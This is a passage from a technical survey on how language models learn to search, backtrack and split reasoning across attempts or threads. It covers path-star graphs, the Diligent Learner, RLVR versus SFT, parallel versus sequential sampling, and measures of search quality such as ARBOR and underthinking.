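During training, however, the model predicts each node from the correct nodes before it. To predict 1 after 7 and 4, it only has to find the edge that starts at 4. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to plan only from the first step. That step requires a series of backward lookups, and the model gets no credit until the whole series is right. With 10 candidate operations for each of five lookups, only one of 100,000 combinations works.

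In the experiments, models fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly but did no better than chance on new graphs of the same shape, which meant they were right about a fifth of the time when there were five paths. This happened with small models trained from scratch, with the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and with Mamba, which isn't a transformer. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) finds that overfitting improved first-step accuracy on the training graphs, while accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance.

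The models could solve the task. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the path from goal to start, even models trained from scratch learned it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) therefore attributes the failure to next-token training rather than to a limit on what a transformer can compute.

Training a model to predict further ahead sometimes helps. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) finds that a model trained to predict two tokens at a time learns to reason backwards from the goal. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on graphs with five paths of length five, and only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them all.

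The task also requires the model to answer without writing any working first. If the model could start by writing the path backwards, no hard step would remain. Writing out a search would also remove the need to plan, because the model could follow one path, see that it ends at the wrong node, and try another. With five paths, this would take three tries on average.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that checking and backtracking can help a model that makes occasional mistakes, but not one that never learned to plan. That seems too pessimistic for a puzzle with so few options. Their objection is stronger when hard choices follow one another. Ten such graphs in a row have 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, possible sequences of choices, too many to try if the only check comes at the end. A model that detects each wrong ending and returns to the latest fork needs only about 30 tries.

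### The Diligent Learner

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, propose a way to learn this kind of recovery starting from gold paths alone. They call a partial solution correct if it can still be completed within a maximum length, T_max. Their method, the Diligent Learner, rests on two assumptions:

1. From any correct partial solution, the model can learn to write a correct next step with probability at least γ, which may be far below 1.
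2. Given a failed chain that is long enough, the model can learn to return to the last point from which the problem is still solvable.

The second assumption relies on hindsight. Their example is to prove that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a² + b² = 6c² if no two of them share a factor. Comparing sizes gives a contradiction when c is the largest but not when it is the smallest, so the solver should go back to the beginning. The solver next compares remainders. Dividing by 2 gives no contradiction, because a and b could both be odd, but the solver should go back only as far as the choice of divisor. Dividing by 3 works, since the left side then leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 and the right side leaves 0.

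The search itself is depth-first, with the three actions that Pyligent later adopted: continue, finish and backtrack. After backtracking, the model continues from the earlier step without seeing the failed branch. If a chain reaches T_max, the program forces a return. The model may try at most B continuations from any one state, where

B = log(T_max/δ)/γ, rounded up.

If the model meets the two assumptions closely enough, it finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − 4δ and backtracks at most (B − 1)(T_max − 1) times.

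If γ is 0.2, T_max is 20 and δ is 0.05, then B is 30, and the search succeeds at least 80% of the time with at most 551 backtracks. A single chain of 18 steps, each with a 20% chance of being right, would succeed about once in 3.8 trillion attempts. The search succeeds far more often because after a failure it redoes only the current step and keeps the correct steps before it.

Ordinary training has no such protection. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct a series of puzzles in which the first step of each has two options, and gradient descent would need exponentially many updates to learn to pick the right one. After SFT on gold paths, a model would solve 20 of these puzzles in a row less than once in a million attempts, so GRPO would have almost no successes to learn from. The Diligent Learner only has to learn to return to the start of the current puzzle, which is easy.

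The Diligent Learner trains backwards from the end of each gold path, as Pyligent does, to keep the amount of computation manageable. By the time it practises from five steps before the end, it can already finish from four, so after a good next step it should reach only a limited number of dead ends before finishing. The program stops any branch that exceeds this limit, which keeps the training searches from growing exponentially.

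### Returning too little or too far

The guarantee depends on the model returning to exactly the right step. In the numerical example, it has to do this in all but 0.025% of failed chains. Accuracy in practice is still far lower. Only 48% of Pyligent's backtracks in the hidden graph task were perfect.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that backtracking too far is a more serious error than not backtracking far enough. A model that doesn't backtrack far enough is still on the failed branch, but it can backtrack again. If this happens with some fixed probability, the number of backtracks increases by a constant factor. A model that backtracks too far discards correct steps and has to find them again. They compare this to the board game Chutes and Ladders, in which one unlucky move can undo a lot of progress. They therefore suggest training the model to err on the side of backtracking too little.

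Always backtracking by a single step is also inefficient. Suppose a mistake only becomes visible 10 steps later and each state has three plausible continuations. A depth-first search may then try 3¹⁰ = 59,049 endings before it reconsiders the mistake. Tree of Thoughts backtracks one step at a time, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that it takes exponential time on one of their examples.

The first assumption may also fail on longer problems. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured γ on a logic-circuit reconstruction task that gets harder with each step. γ fell faster than linearly with depth for small models and declined somewhat less for frontier models. If γ dropped from 0.2 to 0.02 in the example above, the search would need up to 300 tries per state instead of 30.

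### When gold paths slow the search down

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua design a method around what a model can learn. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) analyzes what SFT and RLVR do to the same simple model. The model's task is to reach a target leaf in a graph where W branches lead out from a fork. Each branch has K stages, and each stage consists of two nodes joined by L parallel edges. Single edges connect each stage to the next and the last stage to a leaf.

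The model chooses each move based only on which edge it just crossed and in which direction. It learns the map in pretraining, so at first it picks at random among all the edges at its current node, including the one it arrived by.

SFT then trains the model on shortest paths from the start to the leaves. These paths contain only forward moves, so the model learns to continue forward after a forward move. Its probabilities after a backward move don't change, because the training data has no examples of one.

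In RLVR, the model makes its own attempts, which run into wrong branches. It receives a reward for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each move, so it learns to go straight to the end of a branch and, if the target isn't there, straight back to the fork.

Wei and Kim prove that the expected time to reach a target grows as WK after RLVR and as W · Lᴷ after SFT. For W = 3, K = 3 and L = 5, these terms are 9 and 375. They describe growth and leave out constant factors, so they aren't numbers of moves. For a graph this small, one can calculate the average number of moves directly:

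| Model | Average moves to reach the target |
|---|---|
| After pretraining only | 438 |
| After SFT on shortest paths | about 3,180 |
| After RLVR with a length penalty | 36 |

Training on perfect solutions thus makes the search about seven times slower than no fine-tuning at all.

To leave a wrong branch, the SFT model has to make two correct choices at each stage. At the first node, five of the six edges lead back towards the fork, so it continues with probability 5/6. At the second, only one of the six does, so the probability is 1/6. If it picks any other edge, it faces forward again and runs all the way to the leaf, as SFT has taught it to do. It therefore has to get through all three stages without a mistake, which has a probability of (5/6 × 1/6)³, or about 1 in 373. Getting from the leaf back to the fork takes it about 1,580 moves on average, compared with seven after RLVR. Before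 fine-tuning, a wrong turn wasted fewer moves because the model often turned round again soon afterwards.

Each additional stage multiplies the time by roughly (L + 1)²/L, which is 7.2 here. This is more than the theorem's factor of L, and Wei and Kim's written proof establishes Lᴷ only as a lower bound.

An outside program can prevent most of the damage by stopping the model from crossing any edge twice in the same direction. The growth term for SFT then falls from W · Lᴷ to WKL, or from 375 to 45. The model still wastes time proposing moves that the program blocks, but it can no longer return to the leaf repeatedly.

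RLVR doesn't improve every choice from the start. Early in training, a model facing backwards in the middle of a branch may have turned round by accident rather than because it reached a dead end, so the updates can briefly favour turning forward again. This effect disappears as the forward moves become reliable. In a simulation with 15 branches of 15 stages, the average time settled at 900 moves, which is 4WK. The 36 moves in the table follow the same formula.

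### How far the proof carries over

The exponential gap depends on how simple the theoretical model is. That model has separate probabilities for each edge and direction, so nothing it learns about moving forward affects how it moves back. A language model uses the same parameters in every situation, so SFT on gold paths could change its backtracking for better or worse. It can also use its earlier text to identify which branches have failed.

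The model's moves also don't depend on the target named in the prompt, so it can't learn which branch to choose and has to try branches at random, even after RLVR. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph, the target determines the right branch, and a model that learned to use the target would not need to backtrack.

In the proof, each RLVR attempt continues until it reaches the target, however long that takes. Every attempt therefore earns the same reward for success, and all the learning comes from the length penalty. The theorem is about shortening searches that would have succeeded anyway. In practice, attempts have a token limit, and every attempt at a hard problem may fail. Wei and Kim expect a fixed limit to work much like the penalty, but they don't prove it.

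### Learning recovery by imitation

The gap arises because the shortest paths used for SFT contain no failures, not because of SFT itself. Wei and Kim prove that if the pretrained model is instead fine-tuned on the RLVR model's traces, its expected search time also grows as WK. These traces include wrong branches and the steps back out of them, so imitation is enough to teach backtracking. The advantage of RLVR in this setting is that it produces such traces by itself.

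Training examples that cover only some of the backward moves also help. In simulations with six branches, Wei and Kim added examples for a random fraction of these moves, and the search became shorter as the fraction grew. This fits the warm-up experiments on Countdown, in which a single backtrack per example made a large difference.

The full guarantee, however, holds only if the traces cover every kind of backward move. That is possible in a small graph, but a language model can make far more kinds of mistakes than any dataset can include. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua criticise ASTRO for incomplete coverage. Its failed branches come from a different model than the one being trained, so the trained model may get little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Beresnev and colleagues avoid this in Pyligent by building the backtracking examples from the trained model's own failures.

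## One long search against many independent attempts

A model that backtracks uses tokens on failed branches. A developer could instead use those tokens for independent attempts at the problem and keep one that works. Teaching a model to search is worthwhile only if a single long chain performs at least as well as this simpler method with the same amount of computation.

### What equal compute means

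Equal numbers of tokens do not cost the same, because the cost of attention grows with the square of a chain's length. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and colleagues count the operations needed to write a text of T tokens as

L × [c · T + d · T(T + 1)/2],

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token), and c is the work per layer that a token needs wherever it stands. Their 17-million-parameter model has L = 8, d = 512 and c ≈ 2.2 million.

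| Operations (billions) | One chain of 4,000 tokens | Four chains of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Work that doesn't depend on position | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Attention to earlier tokens | 32.8 | 8.2 |
| Total | 104.1 | 79.5 |

The single chain takes 31% more compute. If an attempt took only 200 tokens, the compute used for the long chain would be enough for 28 attempts instead of 20. Wider models reach the same overhead at longer lengths. A model 16 times as wide, with the same proportions, would use 31% more compute for one chain of 64,000 tokens than for four of 16,000.

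### Countdown and Sudoku

Qin and colleagues trained two kinds of small model from scratch: a *backtracking model*, which learned from full depth-first search traces, and a *direct model*, which learned from only the path to the solution in each trace. The models had 17 million parameters for Countdown with four numbers and 38 million for hard Sudoku boards, which start with only about 20 of their 81 cells filled in.

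The depth-first solver found a solution to 57% of the 500,000 Countdown training problems, and the direct model trained only on those problems. The Sudoku solver, which also used seven common human techniques to rule out digits, solved 98% of the boards.

The backtracking model wrote one chain of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model made n independent attempts and got credit if any of them was correct. Qin and colleagues tested both on the same 200 unseen problems per game and compared them at equal numbers of operations.

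The direct model scored higher at every budget on Countdown, while the backtracking model scored higher at every budget on Sudoku, though its lead shrank as the budget grew. In both games, the direct model gained about the same number of points each time its compute doubled, while the backtracking model gained fewer with each doubling. A score near 50% on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the consistent direction of the gap across budgets matters more than its size at any one budget.

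### Two explanations for the loss on Countdown

The first explanation is that training on fixed search traces commits the model to a weak strategy. Qin and colleagues counted how many wrong endings each model reached before its first correct solution. The backtracking model tended to reach more wrong endings on the problems where the solver did. Of the problems the direct model could solve, it solved most within ten attempts, far fewer than the solver needed, and the problems it solved in the fewest attempts were different from the solver's.

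To test this, they trained a backtracking model on a mixture of 32 breadth-first and depth-first strategies. It did better than the original and came close to the success rate of the traces, but it did not overtake the direct model. As model size increased from 3 million to 144 million parameters, the direct model kept improving on Countdown but the backtracking model did not, presumably because it was already near the limit its traces set. On Sudoku, where the traces solved nearly every board, both models improved with size.

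The second explanation is that a model trained to write out every step gets little practice at working steps out without writing them down. The shortened trace, which leaves out the last step of each branch, tests this. With the full token budget, the original backtracking model solved 102 of the 200 problems and the shortened-trace model solved 124. The shortened-trace model solved 41 problems that the original missed and missed 19 that the original solved, a split that chance would rarely produce. This brought it roughly level with the direct model, although Qin and colleagues note in their summary that the direct model kept an edge at larger budgets. The result shows that the model could do the last step without writing it, but not that it became a better reasoner, since shorter branches also let more of the search fit into 4,096 tokens.

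### Why depth favours the chain

Neither explanation accounts for Sudoku, whose traces also come from one fixed solver and spell out every step. Qin and colleagues suspected that the difference comes from the depth of the search tree. A Countdown solution takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill.

They therefore built a deeper Countdown by stacking two puzzles. The player gets eight numbers, must combine the first four to make the fifth, and then uses the remaining four to reach the final target. The direct model's lead shrank sharply, and at some budgets the backtracking model did better. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. This narrowed the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, but the results at 17 million were unclear.

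If a model can detect when the first half of a solution is correct, it can keep that half and work only on the second within the same chain, as with a row of path-star graphs. If each attempt at a half has a 10% chance of success, this takes the equivalent of ten full attempts on average, compared with 100 independent attempts at the whole solution.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, give a case where short attempts do no better than chance. A graph consists of two separate paths of length L, and the model has to say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as the start. They assume that a chain can only look up the neighbours of one node at a time. Then L − 1 look-ups (99 for L = 100) always settle the question, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer (49 for L = 100) the answer is right exactly half the time. They found much the same pattern when they tested reasoning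 models, where voting over many chains did not help if the chains were below a minimum length.

They also prove an exponential gap for graphs with a choice of routes at every junction. A chain somewhat too short to explore reliably does only slightly better than chance, and the number of such chains needed to make up for their short length grows exponentially with the number of junctions. This gap doesn't arise in Countdown, because even a very short attempt has room for a complete solution.

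### Reinforcement learning reverses the ranking

Qin and colleagues then continued training both Countdown models with GRPO, on the problems they had already seen.

The backtracking model improved at every budget. At 4,096 tokens it went from 51% to nearly 70%, above the 57% of the solver it had imitated. The set of problems it solved with few mistakes also looked less like the solver's. This is the best evidence for the first explanation, since the same model found a better way to search once it no longer had to reproduce the traces.

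After GRPO, the direct model was much better at a single attempt, solving 82 of the 200 problems (41%). Before GRPO, it could already solve all 82 within 64 attempts. But training made its attempts so alike that additional ones helped little. This loss of variety often lowers pass@k after reinforcement learning. At large budgets, the backtracking model now outperformed the direct model, but it only about matched what the direct model had achieved with many attempts before GRPO.

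So a comparison made after supervised fine-tuning can mislead a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning next. It is uncertain how far this holds beyond one small model. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) also applied GRPO to a model trained on Countdown search traces. That model had 228 million parameters and the same 4,096-token limit, and it gained only 2.7 points.

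### Who picks the winner

In all of these results, the direct model counts as correct if any of its attempts is correct, which assumes a perfect verifier. That is reasonable for Countdown and Sudoku, but many problems have no such verifier.

Majority voting needs no verifier, but on Countdown the direct model was about as accurate with it as with a single attempt. Part of the reason is specific to Countdown, where many problems have several correct solutions, so correct attempts split the vote.

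Voting suits mathematics better, since different arguments lead to the same answer, but as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will be right 97% of the time, yet with enough attempts the vote is almost always wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026) measured this in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B at each MATH-500 problem. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of problems, but the vote was correct on 45%, a level it had reached by about 64 attempts.

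A learned verifier, such as a reward model or a language model acting as judge, can do better than voting, but it sometimes accepts wrong answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out the consequences. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the program picks at random among the accepted answers, n attempts succeed with probability

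(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ], where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

The bracketed term is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct. More attempts raise only the bracketed term. The table applies the formula to a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Attempts | p = 10%, perfect verifier | p = 10%, this verifier | p = 1%, perfect verifier | p = 1%, this verifier |
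|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 29.3% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 60.1% | 14.9% | 9.5% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 66.7% | 47.4% | 15.1% |

The verifier's errors do little harm with a few attempts but a great deal with many, and they do the most harm on hard problems, where wrong answers outnumber right ones. Adding more judges may not help. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

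A wrong answer can also be worse than none. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculates that if the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts is zero for almost every model it examined.

The same formula also gives the success rate of a single chain if its guesses are independent and it stops at the first one it accepts, with the model's own checking in place of the verifier. A perfect outside checker therefore helps independent attempts more than it helps a chain that has to judge itself. Without a perfect checker, the comparison depends on whether the model checks its work better or worse than the available verifier.

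### Reasoning models asked to try again

Experiments on large reasoning models usually compare independent attempts with sequential ones, in which the model is given its earlier solution and tries again. Retrying this way is coarser than backtracking within a chain, and the experiments' results conflict.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent attempts did better than sequential ones on competition mathematics and programming with Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The gap remained when they used the same method to pick the answer for both, even with a perfect verifier. Placing 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before the problem did not lower accuracy, so longer input was not the cause either.

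The most likely cause was that the models explored less when they could see earlier solutions. They reasoned much more briefly and often repeated themselves. On one problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 in its seventh solution and again in its eighth, with almost the same argument. But Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, not the compute. The independent attempts also used more tokens, because later solutions in a sequence came with less reasoning.

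Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, matched the token budgets and got the opposite result. Sequential revision did better in 43 of 45 combinations of model, benchmark and number of attempts. With six attempts on AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with sequential revision and 30.0% with voting over independent attempts. However, each attempt had at most 4,096 tokens, which is short for a competition problem. A sequential attempt can continue unfinished work, while an independent attempt that reaches the limit is wasted, much like the short chains on Mirtaheri and colleagues' graphs. Gu and colleagues set no such limit, which may explain much of the disagreement.

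The two methods also combine well. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model solving competitive programming problems levelled off at about 55% when it repeatedly checked and revised one solution. Running 16 of these sequences in parallel and ranking the results raised this to about 61% and used 7.6 million tokens.

### Letting the model split its own search

In all of these methods, the developer decides how to divide the compute. Pan and colleagues instead trained a model to control the division, an approach they call Adaptive Parallel Reasoning (APR). While writing its chain, the model can issue a *spawn* command containing several short messages. Each message starts a child thread, a separate run of the same model that receives only that message. The child threads run at the same time, and each ends with a *join* command that sends a message back. The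 parent thread then continues with the returned messages in its context.

Suppose the Countdown numbers are 22, 26, 31 and 53 and the target is 27. The parent might give one child the state after 53 − 22 = 31 and another the state after 31 − 22 = 9. The first child finds 31 ÷ 31 = 1 and 26 + 1 = 27 and returns that solution. The second cannot reach 27 and returns nothing. The failed branches stay in the child threads, so they don't fill the parent's context or interfere with its search.

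Pan and colleagues first trained a model on traces from a solver that handed parts of its search to child threads, and then trained it with GRPO. They compared it with a model of the same size trained on single-thread traces.

| Comparison on Countdown | One thread | APR |
|---|---|---|
| Context of 4,096 tokens, after GRPO | 60.0% | 83.4% |
| About 20,000 tokens in total, before GRPO | 66.6% (vote over 7 searches) | 80.1% |
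| About 5 seconds per problem | 57.3% | 75.2% |

APR did worse below about 4,000 total tokens because its commands take up tokens. The comparison by time ran APR's child threads on the other seven GPUs of an eight-GPU server, so it measures how well the method uses extra hardware. The study also omits the most informative comparison, which is with a direct model that makes many short attempts. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, such a model had beaten trace-trained search on the same game.

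GRPO raised APR's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4% and the average number of child threads from 6.1 to 8.2. When Pan and colleagues made the model use ten threads, its accuracy was 83.2% before GRPO and 83.3% after. Reinforcement learning taught the model to search more widely, but there was no sign that it chose its steps any better.

### Threads in general reasoning models

In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B. They used GPT-5 to mark the parts of 959 existing chains that could run in parallel. They fine-tuned the model on these marked chains, ran a round of self-training, and then trained it with a version of GRPO that gives correct answers a bonus of up to 0.2 for shortening the longest thread.

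The bonus exposed a flaw in the usual formula. If every attempt in a group is correct, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation scales these small differences up to the same range as differences between correct and incorrect attempts. Training then favors speed over correctness. Leaving out the division raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 74.8% to 79.9%.

ThreadWeaver averaged 71.9% across six benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for a model trained in the same way to reason in one thread. The longest run of tokens that had to be generated in sequence fell from 15,100 to 13,200. On 50 MATH problems, ThreadWeaver took 142 seconds per problem on four GPUs, compared with 162 seconds on one GPU without threads. These savings were modest and required extra computation. On AIME 2024, ThreadWeaver generated about 21,100 tokens per problem in total, compared with 19,400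 for the one-thread model.

ThreadWeaver's threads mostly divide a problem into parts needed for the answer. In *Parason*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these *subtasks* from *trials*, in which threads try rival approaches, as in a search. They used a model to label the steps that could run in parallel in nine models' reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, trials made up more than half of these steps for every model, and 65.5% for DeepSeek-V4. Parason trains an 8-billion-parameter model to use both kinds of thread and returns all the threads' findings to the main chain.

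Its best version averaged 84.7% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 81.0% for ThreadWeaver, and its longest path was about the same length. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, running the threads side by side took 487 seconds instead of 716. Zhang and colleagues' headline speed-up of about 1.7 is the total number of tokens the model writes divided by the number on its longest path. This ratio measures how much of the model's own work can overlap. A one-thread model that wrote fewer tokens could close part of the gap. On AIME 2024, for example, ThreadWeaver's ratio is 1.25 by this measure but 1.14 against the one-thread model.

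## How well trained models search, and whether the written steps matter

Extra tokens and threads help only if the model uses them to explore parts of the search tree it hasn't covered. Accuracy is a poor measure of this, because a model can search badly and still guess the right answer. Some researchers therefore examine the search itself, and others ask whether the written search has much effect on the answer.

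### What counts as a systematic search

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call a search systematic if every move is legal, the search reaches a solution, and every state it visits helps to reach a solution or rule out a dead end. Their examples of failure include two attempts to make 24 from 2, 8, 12 and 13. One model computed 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 at least three times before it found 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Another repeated the same passage 90 times and ran out of tokens.

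Repeating a branch wastes tokens, but skipping one can make success impossible. Suppose a problem takes three left-or-right choices and its only solution is left, right, left. If the model never tries going right after the first left, it will fail even if it visits every ending outside that branch.

The risk grows with depth. Lu and colleagues consider a binary tree of depth d with m solutions and a model that has enough tokens to search all of it. If q is the chance that the model doesn't skip the branch it needs at a given point, they put its chance of finding a solution at

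1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

The table applies the formula to a model that skips the branch it needs 5% of the time.

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.0% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 37.7% | 99.1% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 57.0% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6.1% |

With ten solutions, the model looks almost perfect up to depth 20 and then fails increasingly often. A benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions would therefore miss this weakness. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but a model that skips a branch loses every solution on it, so real performance would start to fall at a shallower depth than the right-hand column suggests. But the formula also assumes that every skipped branch is one the model needs. If half the skips were harmless, then at depth 50 the model would find a single solution 29% of the time instead of 8%.

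Lu and colleagues measured coverage directly by asking six models to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated elements. All six missed a larger share as the number of orderings rose, and the smaller models declined faster. The strongest were OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from the first half of 2025, so newer models may handle much longer lists. The task is also stricter than most, which usually require only one solution.

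### Rebuilding the tree from a chain

In most tasks, it is hard to tell from a step's text alone whether it is a repeat or abandons a good branch, because that depends on what the model established perhaps hundreds of lines earlier. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovers this information by rebuilding the search tree from the finished chain.

A language model labels each step with one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking a result or rejecting one. An ordinary program then replays the labelled steps and builds the tree. Because the tasks have exact rules, the program can compute whether a solution is still reachable from each state. Fixed rules then flag 11 kinds of failure.

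In one attempt to make 24 from 2, 2, 3 and 3, for example, the model computed (3 × 2) × (3 + 2) = 30 and rejected it. Three steps later it tried (2 × 3) × (2 + 3). The text differs, but the program matches both steps to the same state and records a repeat.

Li and colleagues applied ARBOR to 11,718 attempts by Qwen3-8B at the Game of 24, zebra puzzles and planning tasks. The table shows seven of the failures. The middle column gives the typical share of a chain's tokens taken up by one failure. For an abandoned or rejected branch, this covers everything the model writes until it returns, or the rest of the chain if it never does. The last column compares attempts of the same length on the same task. A value above 1 means the odds of a wrong answer are higher when the failure occurs.

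| Failure | Share of the chain | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving the same result again | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| Building on a rejected hypothesis | 0.4% | 0.66 |
| Repeating a check when nothing has changed | 0.3% | 0.37 |
| Abandoning a branch that could still succeed | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| Dropping an achievable subgoal | 46.7% | 1.24 |
| Rejecting a good branch for a false reason | 37.5% | 0.87 |
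| Deriving a result that doesn't follow | 2.6% | 2.90 |

Repetition was frequent but did little harm. In the Game of 24, the model built on a rejected hypothesis 2.6 times per 100 steps, typically 79 steps after rejecting it. Its output almost never indicated that it was reconsidering the hypothesis, and in 78% of cases the branch could not lead to a solution. Repeated checks were associated with fewer wrong answers, probably because a model that has found a correct solution often checks it several times.

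Li and colleagues looked at 441 attempts that ran out of tokens on problems the model had finished in another attempt, and estimated that only 2% would have finished without the repeated steps. Dead ends, which are states with no route to the solution, used far more of the budget. On zebra puzzles, they took up 58% of the tokens in attempts that ran out, compared with 25% in attempts that finished. Recognising a dead end early would therefore save more tokens than remembering past steps.

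The large figures for abandoned branches and subgoals are harder to interpret because later work may reach the answer by another route. The odds ratios near 1 suggest that it often does. The model also returned to 71% of its abandoned branches in the Game of 24, but to only 22% in the planning tasks. Abandoning a correct solution did more harm, and 31% of the failed attempts at the Game of 24 had contained a complete, correct solution at some point.

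Four researchers who work on language models checked a sample of the flagged steps. They confirmed 78% of the unsupported results and 64% of the repeats but only 32% of the abandoned branches and subgoals, so the figures for abandonment are the least certain. Li and colleagues also tuned the method to the Qwen3 family, where all 11 kinds of failure persisted from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Only one, building on rejected hypotheses, became rarer with each increase in size.

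### Switching ideas too early

Other researchers had already described abandoned branches as *underthinking*. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, split the chains of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview wherever the model switched to a new idea. On AIME 2024, wrong answers contained 418% more switches and 225% more tokens than correct ones. *SmartSwitch* (2025) similarly finds that premature switches are more common on harder problems and in wrong answers.

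In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, QwQ went through 25 ideas. The first would have led to the answer, but the model left it after 411 tokens and wrote about 7,270 more without success. They measure this with an underthinking score, the average over all wrong answers of

1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct idea) / (tokens in the whole answer).

This example scores 0.95. An answer with no correct idea scores 0, because the model had nothing worth pursuing.

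Over 70% of the wrong answers appeared to contain at least one correct idea, but language models judged whether each idea was correct. In a test, these judges accepted 18% of wrong ideas. If their errors are independent, they have an 87% chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong ideas. Many of the answers counted in the 70% could therefore contain no correct idea.

More accurate models also don't consistently have lower underthinking scores. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than QwQ on both AIME 2024 and the hardest MATH-500 problems. Its underthinking score was lower on AIME (37% against 65%) but higher on the MATH-500 problems (65% against 58%).

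To reduce premature switching, Wang and colleagues made words that introduce a new idea, such as "alternatively", less likely during generation. This raised QwQ's accuracy on their test sets without further training. However, Li and colleagues found that half of the switches marked by such words left a branch that was already a dead end, so penalizing the words discourages justified backtracking about as often as premature switching.

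### The share of failed steps

Hard problems may cause both the switching and the errors. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* controls for this by comparing chains for the same question. The researchers collected 16 chains per question from each of ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each chain into a graph and marked the steps in abandoned branches. The *failed-step fraction* is the share of a chain's steps that were marked.

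A lower fraction was associated with higher accuracy for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. Shorter chains and less rechecking were usually associated with higher accuracy too, but less consistently. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics, more rechecking was associated with more correct answers. How early the first failure occurred in the chain made little difference.

The measure can also help choose among attempts. The researchers sampled 64 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. This raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random pick, even though Claude drew the graphs without seeing the correct answers.

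They treat this as evidence that failed steps cause errors, but a chain that starts with a good idea will have few failed steps and tend to end well. Their experiment on deleting failed branches is better evidence that failed steps do harm. The fraction of failed steps mostly reflects how much the model needed to search, so a low fraction doesn't mean that it searches well. A lucky first guess has a fraction of zero, while a depth-first solver may abandon hundreds of branches and still find every solution.

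### Traces from the wrong maze

All these measures assume that the written steps show how the model reaches its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the steps have to make sense. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 30 × 30 mazes, using A* traces in the format Lehnert and colleagues used. For a second set of models, they shuffled the traces among the mazes. Each example still ended with the correct plan for its own maze, but the search before it came from a different maze with a different start and goal.

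The table gives the share of new mazes solved by models trained on 500,000 mazes of the same kind. One kind has no loops, and the other follows the method used for Searchformer.

| Mazes | Plans only | Matching traces | Mismatched traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops, after GRPO | – | 89.6% | 99.5% |
| Searchformer-style | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Searchformer-style, after GRPO | – | 89.1% | 98.5% |

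The models trained on mismatched traces did at least as well as the others, although none of their correct plans came after a valid search of the maze. Fine-tuning the pretrained Qwen3-8B in the same ways gave largely similar results.

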